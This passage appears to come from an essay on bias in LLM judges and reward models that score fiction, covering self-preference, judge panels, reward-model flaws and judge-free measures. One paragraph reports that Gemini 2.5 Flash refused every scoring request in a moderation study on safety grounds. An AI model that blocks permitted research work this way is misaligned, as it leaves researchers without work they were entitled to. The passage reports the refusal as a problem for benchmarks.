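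The stories should come from sources including people and models with and without safety training, and each judge should score all of them. A judge shows self-preference if it favours only stories by the model it was built from. If the judges with and without safety training both favour all the AI stories over human stories that readers like just as much, safety training isn't needed to explain the preference.

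An editor could test for flatness more directly by giving the story of Elias and Mara two endings, neither of them violent or obscene. In one, Mara forgives Elias over supper, and in the other she leaves in the morning without an answer. If only the safety-trained judge preferred the reconciliation more than readers did, that would suggest safety training can make judges favor tidy resolutions. Using the same story would also control for differences in characters and prose quality between authors.

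### Panels, reward models and judge-free measures

Averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces a bias that only one judge has, but not one they all share. If one of seven judges gives its own model's stories an extra 0.7 points, the panel's average rises by only 0.1.

A simple average of judges' preferences can still be heavily biased, as in the apology test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used 11 judges from five developers, and although one judge strongly disliked apologies, their net preferences averaged about 46 points in favour of the apologetic answer. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose panel members with their known biases in mind, the panels agreed more with people and were less affected by irrelevant wording, but even the best panels remained sensitive to it.

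A safety-tuned judge may also refuse to score a story. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) studied how commercial models moderate content and used other models to judge the replies. According to Lantern, which summarises the study, the researchers tried to add Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge, but it blocked every request on safety grounds. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all their requests. Refusals like this could leave a fiction benchmark with different judges for dark stories than for harmless ones, so its developers should publish how often each judge refuses.

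Trained reward models, which did better than prompted judges on LitBench, learn from readers' choices instead of relying on a general assistant's taste. They also learn whatever else those readers favour. Reddit voters liked warm family relationships, so a reward model could give higher scores to stories with a reconciliation even if it had no safety training.

Reward models have other weaknesses. JudgeBiasBench added an irrelevant statement of the author's race or gender to the start of the better answer. Stating the author's race reversed 55 per cent of the correct verdicts of the reward model built on Tulu 3. First-person narrators often describe themselves this way, so a similar effect in fiction could be serious.

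Zhou and colleagues reduced such biases by adding the features the judge favored to the worse answers in its training data, so that it learned not to rely on them. The judge's general accuracy stayed largely the same. A similar method might work for dark fiction, using pairs in which readers preferred the darker story. Developers would first need enough readers' verdicts to identify those pairs.

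Measures that need no judge avoid the risk of a judge marking a story down for depicting a murder, but they are poor substitutes for readers. Tutone and colleagues compared seven such measures with readers' marks. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with perceived creativity. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and marks for elaboration. Readers also gave slightly lower marks to less predictable stories, so a program that rewarded unpredictability would have favored stories they liked slightly less.

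All seven measures score one story at a time, so their failure is weak evidence against measures of variety across many stories. A program can count how often the name Elias appears without judging the stories. A benchmark could use programs to measure variety and have people read a sample of the stories, with extra attention to the dark ones, where a safety-tuned judge seems most likely to disagree with human readers.
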